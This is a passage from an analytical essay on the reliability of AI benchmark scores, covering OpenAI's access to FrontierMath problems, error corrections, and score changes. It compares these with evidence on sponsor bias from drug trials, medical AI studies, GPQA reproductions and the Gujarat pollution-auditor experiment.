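The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for it and Epoch AI 11%. Readers should therefore avoid comparing a developer's own figure with one from Epoch AI. OpenAI's launch chart put the company's own result for o3 next to the 2% of earlier models, which seems to come from Epoch AI's tests. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, sensibly advises readers to check the version numbers of both the model and the test.

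### What the held-out problems show

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out what OpenAI had by the spring of 2026. In Tiers 1 to 3, it had the questions to all 290 private problems and the answers to 237, which leaves 53 with the answers held out. In Tier 4, the division was the 28 and 20 described above. Epoch AI has published scores on both parts for two OpenAI models:

| Model and problems | Shared part | Held-out part | Gap |
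|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 points |

OpenAI had the answers to all 28 shared problems in Tier 4, yet GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of them and GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21. This is strong evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, since a model that had would have got nearly all of them right. Milder effects, such as choosing training material to suit the problems, are much harder to rule out.

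#### Tiers 1 to 3

The ten-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction one would expect if access had helped. Its standard error, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is:

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 53) = 0.075, or 7.5 points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −5 to +25 points. Epoch AI is right that the difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that access made no difference. If it produced the whole ten-point gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% on these tiers was about eight points too high:

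237 ÷ 290 × 10 points = 8 points

The held-out set has only 53 problems, too few to settle whether access to the other problems affected scores. Comparing scores on the two sets would detect a real ten-point gap only about one time in four. Splitting the 290 problems equally would have raised this to only about two times in five. With a benchmark of this size, an evaluator can detect only very large effects of access, unless they also use results from other developers' models to reduce the noise.

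The comparison has another weakness, which more problems wouldn't fix. OpenAI had the held-out questions, so the gap measures only the benefit of also having the answers. As with the held-out X-rays, a developer that has the questions can work out the answers and train on them, which raises both scores together. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the 42% is a score on questions the company already had.

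#### Tier 4

Tier 4 offers a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI didn't receive its 20 held-out questions under the agreement. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did much better on those questions than on the ones OpenAI had been given. If the two sets were equally hard and access had no effect, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time.

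Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had already found a similar pattern with the older GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 held out. But the three models were tested on the same 48 problems and tend to solve the same ones, so their results are much weaker confirmation than three separate tests would be.

Seeing a problem in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so it is more plausible that the held-out problems happen to be easier, at least for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro, meaning no sign that the model was tuned to the problems OpenAI had. This is correct, but a difference in difficulty could also hide such an effect. For example, if OpenAI's access to the shared problems raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score on them from 15% to 25%, the table would look the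 same.

The held-out questions may also be less secret than they were. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website, which meant sending those questions to OpenAI's servers. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it set the app not to store the conversations or use them for training. The questions are still safe if OpenAI kept no usable record either, but outsiders can't check this.

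#### The scores that are missing

We could use other developers' models to measure how much easier the held-out problems are, and then correct for difficulty as described earlier. FrontierMath suits this well because OpenAI has exclusive access and its rivals had only the public samples.

But the published results for those rivals don't split the scores this way. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives overall scores of 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4. It says OpenAI's models had shown no statistically significant difference between the two parts, but gives no such comparison for Google's. *AI co-mathematician* likewise reports only a total score, 23 out of 48, for Google DeepMind's system.

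This missing detail could change the conclusion. The table shows two hypothetical ways in which Google DeepMind's 23 correct answers could be distributed, and what each would imply for GPT-5.4 Pro, whose own gap is −30 points:

| If Google DeepMind's system solved | Its gap | Corrected gap for GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 28 shared and 14 of 20 held out | −38 points | +8 points |
| 13 of 28 shared and 10 of 20 held out | −4 points | −26 points |

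In the first case, GPT-5.4 Pro would have done somewhat better on the shared problems than their difficulty suggests. In the second, there would be no sign that access helped. With so few problems, one outside model's scores couldn't show which case is true, but Epoch AI has tested dozens of models and could publish their scores on both parts without revealing any problems.

Google DeepMind's test also shows that a developer doesn't need to have the problems to get a good score. Epoch AI's staff typed in the questions and collected the answers themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

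### Errors in 42% of the problems

When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and human reviewers began to check them.

The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

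| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". One of the public sample problems, for example, contained a wording mistake. Several models had been correctly answering the problem as written, but their answer differed from the one its author intended.

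Such errors mostly lower scores. After the correction, scores rose for all models and the ranking stayed similar, so there is no sign that the errors had favoured OpenAI much over its rivals. They did distort what the benchmark showed about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time couldn't solve more than about 70% of Tiers 1 to 3 even with many attempts, but some of the problems that seemed unsolvable probably contained errors.

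The errors also make the earlier comparison of shared and held-out problems less reliable, since all its scores come from the uncorrected version. If more of the shared Tier 4 problems were faulty, the held-out ones would have looked easier for that reason alone. Epoch AI could repeat the comparison with the corrected key.

Wrong answers in the key can help detect memorisation. A model that works out a problem itself will rarely arrive at the same wrong 20-digit number as the key, unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. If OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers on the shared problems more often than other developers' models did, that would be strong evidence that the answers had been used in training. Epoch AI has the records to check this too.

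Secrecy probably let the errors go unnoticed for longer. Anyone can examine a public benchmark and report errors, but Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to show the private problems to outsiders.

Correcting errors found while testing a particular model risks favoring that model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, and all the models that gained from the corrections were OpenAI's. Epoch AI handled this fairly. For one problem, it could regrade the answers models had already given. For the other, it reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. But each problem was worth about two points, and checking only the items that a funder's model fails inflates that model's score, as in the blurred X-ray example. Reviewing the whole benchmark at once, as Epoch AI did later that year, avoids this.

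### Where the scores stand now

When the corrected version came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both rankings, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, so a developer can reach such scores without that access. This doesn't show whether access helped OpenAI's much weaker models in 2024 and 2025.

By autumn 2026, the newest OpenAI models were slightly ahead on Tier 4. In Epoch AI's chart of the scores, which He reproduces, Claude Fable is at about 90% and OpenAI's latest models are a little higher. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 97.6% for that model, which means it missed only one of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4.

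The other scores in OpenAI's announcement are less stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared saved copies of the page. The Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within hours, and was 83% the next day. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back, while GPT-6 Astra's score didn't change. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

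Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so the changes in Claude Fable 5.1's score correspond to 36 correct answers, then 32, then 34. Differences of this size are plausible between runs, but for a few hours the drop to 32 doubled GPT-6 Astra's lead over its main rival, from about 10 points to 20. A buyer comparing models should therefore use the scores on Epoch AI's own page, where one organisation applies the same rules to every model.

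When the best model misses only one problem, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading models. It is also little use for measuring the effect of access, because a model that solves nearly every problem will score close to 100% on both parts.

#### Other developers that pay Epoch AI

OpenAI is no longer the only ranked company that has paid Epoch AI. Google commissioned the evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed both payments and said it had kept editorial control. Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4, so xAI evidently didn't get a flattering result for its payment. The score may even have been too low, because technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch AI generally counted such problems as wrong.

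Epoch AI therefore depends less on any one customer, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry, as with a pooled fund.

#### A test without an answer key

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), avoids some of FrontierMath's weaknesses by design. It consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch AI created the benchmark, so there was no answer key for a funder to request.

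The rules also prevent a repeat of the dispute over o3's computing effort. In Epoch AI's official runs, each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A developer can still spend more in its own tests, but those results don't count towards the score.

The questions are public, however, and the protection ends once someone publishes a solution. By 29 October, people and AI models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Later models may learn these proofs in training. To correct for this, Epoch AI leaves out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, and compares all models on the problems that remain.

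## What sponsorship has been measured to do

FrontierMath has too few held-out problems to show how much OpenAI's access to the others affected its models' scores. Drug trials provide better evidence of how a funder's involvement affects results, because researchers can compare hundreds of them, including trials of the same drugs with different sponsors.

### Drug trials

#### How often sponsors get good results

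*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

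The conclusions favoured the sponsor even more. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Lundh and colleagues also checked for the usual flaws in trials, such as faulty randomisation or losing track of patients. Sponsored studies had no more of these flaws than others, and they more often kept people from knowing who was getting which treatment. A standard quality checklist would therefore have missed whatever made their results more favourable. Similarly, a checklist for AI tests could pass a test that had secret items and a fixed scoring rule, even if its mix of cases suited the funder.

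But the ratio of 1.27 doesn't measure bias alone. Companies decide which products to put through expensive trials, and presumably choose those they expect to do well.

#### When two manufacturers test the same drugs

Trials that compare two companies' drugs are more revealing, because the companies can't both have the better drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of them with company funding. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs renamed "Drug A" and "Drug B" and the doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

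Some of these wins were probably deserved. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. These results agree with two of the three wins in the 2006 paper's title, all but quetiapine's win over olanzapine. If the maker of the best drug runs more trials than its rivals, sponsors' drugs will win more than half of all the trials even without bias. But that can't explain why trials of the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid.

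Heres and colleagues then read the full reports and looked for choices that could have favoured the sponsor. None of the choices in the table requires falsifying data. The last column gives possible equivalents in AI tests.

| Choice | Example from the drug trials | Equivalent in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Allowing up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, though more than 8 mg adds side effects and no benefit | Running a rival's model with unsuitable settings |
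| Speed of dose increases | Running a short trial against a drug that doctors have to introduce slowly | Setting a time limit that cuts off a rival's slower model |
| Participants | Admitting patients whom an older rival drug has already failed to help | Keeping only the items that a rival's model gets wrong |
| Standard for "equally good" | Accepting just over 60% of the rival drug's effect as equivalent | Calling two models equal because a small test found no significant difference |
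| Analysis | Choosing how to treat patients who dropped out after seeing which method gives the better result | Choosing between the average run and the best run after seeing both |

The dose is the clearest example. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg a day in its own trials, while competitors consistently gave patients more of the drug. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. An AI developer does much the same if it spends weeks tuning the instructions for its own model but runs a rival's with default settings.

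Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove any of these choices changed a result. The two researchers who searched for these choices knew who had sponsored each trial, so they may have looked harder where they expected bias.

#### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs, or the same drug against a placebo, but had different sponsors. This keeps companies' choice of which drugs to test from skewing the comparison. The main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In one example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

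The calculation is easiest to follow for the antidepressant paroxetine. When its manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo. The effect of sponsorship for this pair is the difference between the two leads:

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 points

Across all pairs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved. That is about half of the 0.35 standard deviations by which drugs led the placebo, or the weakest drug in the trial, on average. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of coming first in its trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 39%.

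The effect of sponsorship depended on who paid for the other trials. It was 39% of the average lead in the pairs that included trials with no company involvement, and 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where rival manufacturers often have opposite interests. A buyer who compares two AI developers' own benchmarks is in a position similar to the second case, because each developer gains if the other's model does badly.

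#### Design or publication

When Oostrom adjusted for the dose, the length of the trial and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, the effect hardly changed. Such design choices explain an estimated 4% of the effect, but the margin of error extends to 45%.

Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. Oostrom had data on 77 of them, and adding these reduced the effect by 20%. Many others must exist, because the dataset had results for only 23% of the 163 relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials were missing for each one in the dataset, and they resembled the known unpublished ones, the effect would shrink by about 90%. This estimate is rough and depends on strong assumptions about the missing trials.

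These results don't refute Heres and colleagues. Oostrom found that sponsors did choose weaker competitors, but the method compares only trials of the same pair of drugs, so it leaves out any advantage from that choice. The data also don't show how quickly doctors raised the doses or how closely they monitored patients. Antipsychotics made up only about a quarter of the data, too little to show a significant effect by themselves.

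Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. The effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller after this change. Registration may explain only part of the decrease, because attitudes to openness were shifting at the same time and a 2007 US law required companies to report results.

Selective publication could be an even bigger problem in AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, which limits how many a company can run and leave unpublished. An AI developer can test many versions of a model, as Meta did with 27 on Arena, and choose which of dozens of benchmarks to report in its launch announcement. But the figure of one half doesn't apply to AI scores, because the size of the effect depends on how much luck affects each result and how many results go unpublished.

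*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a newer review of hand surgery trials, found no significant effect of industry funding. The main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ratio of the two rates is 1.26, almost exactly the ratio in Cochrane's much larger review. There were too few hand surgery trials to confirm an effect of that size or rule it out.

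### Medical AI

Few researchers have compared company-funded and independent tests of medical AI. Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, did so for software that looks for broken bones on X-rays:

| | Company-funded studies (4) | Other studies (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fracture whom the software flagged | 94% | 89% |
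| Patients without a fracture whom it cleared | 86% | 90% |

Among 100 patients with a fracture and 100 without, the software would classify 180 correctly based on the funded studies and 179 based on the others, so the funded studies don't show it to be more accurate overall. The pattern is consistent with the software flagging fractures more readily in the funded studies, which could still help a company that advertises only the first row. Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant, and with so few studies, the differences could be due to chance.

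An easier answer key in the company-funded studies may explain part of the gap. Two of the independent studies checked the software against CT scans, which show some fractures that X-rays miss. The software found only 42% of the fractures in the study of chest X-rays and 72% in the study of hands and wrists. None of the company-funded studies used CT, possibly because the companies had no access to suitable scans.

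Sorting studies by funding also misses much of the companies' involvement. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Manufacturers directly funded only 14 of the studies, but another 67 had a co-author affiliated with the manufacturer, bringing the total with company involvement to 81. Sorting by funding alone would count those 67 as independent, which would make any real difference between company-linked and independent studies look smaller than it is.

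*Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* shows a similar pattern. Of 31 studies that identified the product or its developer, 16 declared a direct conflict of interest, but the developer had funded only nine.

Comparing results for the same products is more informative. The seven eye-screening systems in the American test described earlier did worse there than in their manufacturers' own tests, though differences between the patients could account for some of that. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analysing deposits in the heart's arteries, reports both results when independent and company-affiliated researchers disagree about a product. Other reviewers can do the same, since an average would hide the disagreement.

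### Developers' own GPQA scores

For AI models that the public can use, outsiders can often repeat a developer's test at modest cost. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in science. It took one leading model from each of eight developers, all released by 2025, and compared the published scores with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
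|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration on this benchmark, but weaker evidence against small exaggerations, because a published score had to be roughly four to six points too high for the difference to count as significant.

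Seven developers' GPQA scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. That could be luck, or the developers may be slightly better at running their own models. The average leaves out Mistral, which hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

#### Why the result may not hold for other tests

A developer can do little to influence a model's GPQA score by changing how the test is run. Epoch AI tried different instructions and settings with one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that could be due to chance.

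The test setup can affect scores much more when a model works through a long task with software tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On another benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to its model. Such differences in setup may be one reason for the lower scores that Sarma and colleagues noted in outside evaluations.

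#### What a repeat run can't check

Epoch AI used the same questions and answer key as the developers. Repeating a test this way shows whether a developer ran it properly and reported the result correctly, but not whether the questions were a fair sample, the key was right, or the questions had appeared in a model's training data.

Suppose an independent laboratory repeats the X-ray company's test in which 80% of the cases are clear. It gets about 90%, as the company did, but both scores are 7.5 points too high. To detect the error, the laboratory would have to draw a new sample of X-rays with the hospital's own proportion of clear cases.

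The comparison also can't detect selective publication, because it starts from scores that developers chose to publish or endorse. Oostrom's findings suggest that much of the bias in drug trials comes from results that companies don't publish.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on remedies comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The new system had four parts:

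1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Other factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually have cost.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
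4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

#### What changed

Under the old system, auditors often made up their readings. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but repeat checks found that 59% did. The made-up readings tended not to stand out. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of what the law allowed, but the checks found only 19% there.

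Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

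#### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the new system got all four parts of the package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the sample into 16 groups of only about 30 factories each. The researchers judged the sample too small even to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept a bribe. And assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

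There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under it fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after a recent surprise check at one of their factories. Higher income alone doesn't explain the improvement, because it would have made audit firms that worked under both systems more honest in both.

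#### Applying this to AI tests

Repeat checks should be easy to adopt for many AI tests. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests with the same model, items and settings, which is simpler than measuring smoke that varies from day to day. Evaluators would then have much less to gain from inventing scores or running a test carelessly. But in Gujarat the law set the pollution limits, and auditors only had to measure and report. Repeat checks wouldn't correct flaws in the design of an AI test, such as too many clear X-rays or a biased answer key.

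The incentives also differ, since Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, while a developer whose model scores poorly may lose only some sales. Fabrication was common in Gujarat, so the reforms had a lot to correct. If most AI evaluators already report what they measure, as the GPQA comparison suggests developers do on that benchmark, the same reforms would improve reporting less.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for payment models that make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports such a change alongside other changes, but it doesn't show that a central fund would work if developers could still choose their evaluators and nobody repeated the tests.
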